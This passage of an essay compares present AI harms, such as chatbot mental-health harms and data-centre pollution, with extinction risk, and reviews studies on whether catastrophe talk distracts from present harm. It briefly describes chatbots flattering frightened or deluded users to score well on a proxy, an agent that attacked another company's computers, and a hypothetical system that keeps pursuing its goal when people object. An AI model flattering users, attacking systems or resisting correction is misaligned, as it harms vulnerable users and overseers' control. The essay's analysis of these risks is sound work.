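| Scale | Individual deaths alleged, overall effect unknown | Hundreds of estimated deaths a year in the United States | Possibly millions of people, with no agreed total | Up to everyone |
| Reversibility | Companies can change or withdraw a model | New harm falls when emissions fall | Partly, through laws, treaties and benefits | Possibly none |
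| Who can act | Companies, doctors, regulators and courts | Operators, electricity companies and regulators | Governments, armies and employers | Developers and governments, mostly beforehand |

Any death is irreversible, but after a present-day harm, other people are left to investigate it, sue over it and prevent the next one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* calls litigation retrospective and slow, which is a serious weakness when millions of teenagers already use chatbots. Litigation would be useless against extinction because no one would be left to sue.

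Even when many people can act, there is no guarantee that anyone will. *AI-driven healthcare* points out that responsibility for harm to mental health can spread across everyone who develops and deploys a system, leaving it unclear who should answer for it. Mississippi and Tennessee have a similar problem with the turbines.

The chatbot column has the most in common with the catastrophic one. Training a model to please users optimises a proxy, and a chatbot that agrees with a frightened or deluded person may score well on that proxy while doing harm, without any plan or hostility. But it does this harm one conversation at a time, and it does nothing to stop its developer from correcting it. A catastrophe would require a system that pursues a goal in the wider world and keeps going when people object.

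That distinction is becoming less clear, because the same complaint can now cover a chatbot that flattered a teenager and an agent that attacked another company's computers. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states' lawsuits over children's safety also cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and that Iowa brings a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

Present and future harm are hard to compare in scale because estimates of future harm are so uncertain. The superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100, applied to eight billion people, is equivalent to about 30 million deaths, or roughly 400,000 a year. That is far more than the 433 deaths a year that Han and colleagues attribute to data centres. If the true chance of extinction is a thousand times smaller, the two figures are about equal. Better monitors and models could improve the data-centre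 estimate, but nobody can check the extinction estimate.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics think the attention given to catastrophic scenarios is itself harmful, because fear of hypothetical AI draws concern away from people whom real systems are hurting. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

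Hoes and Gilardi tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people care less about AI's present harms. In three experiments, participants in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms, or its benefits, and then rated how worried they were about various dangers. The researchers had published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only the convenient results. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, and they remained more worried about biased decisions and lost jobs than about catastrophe.

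This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, and the blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats it as a refutation. But the experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines. Years of coverage might have a different effect, and people who worry about a harm may not do anything about it.

Critics reply that the important distraction happens in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The paper accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction among individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Regulators have limited staff,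 so they have to choose which harms to work on, even if individuals can worry about several at once.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step of the institutional argument. Critics say that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, but the success of ChatGPT may explain both the investment and the talk. They also say it makes technology executives more influential, but the executives might have been influential anyway. Even if the talk did have these effects, critics would still have to show that the effects draw attention away from present harms. The paper concedes that abstract talk about future systems could be a distraction if it explicitly plays down what is happening now. For example, a company facing lawsuits over its chatbot would benefit from shifting discussion to the distant future.

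Warnings about extinction may also hold people's attention less well than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such warnings have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't see how they fit into the story. Public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of these researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or study its long-term effects, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work. If the researchers are right, people who fear extinction have a reason to talk more about present harm.

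To find out whether institutions have been distracted, which headline experiments can't show, researchers could compare how governments divided their money and staff, including inspectors, before and after 2023, when world leaders began to discuss extinction. The answer may also vary by problem. Research on why models flatter users could help protect suicidal teenagers and also help people control more powerful systems. A pollution monitor in south Memphis would help only the people breathing the air there, and it has to compete with other projects for money.
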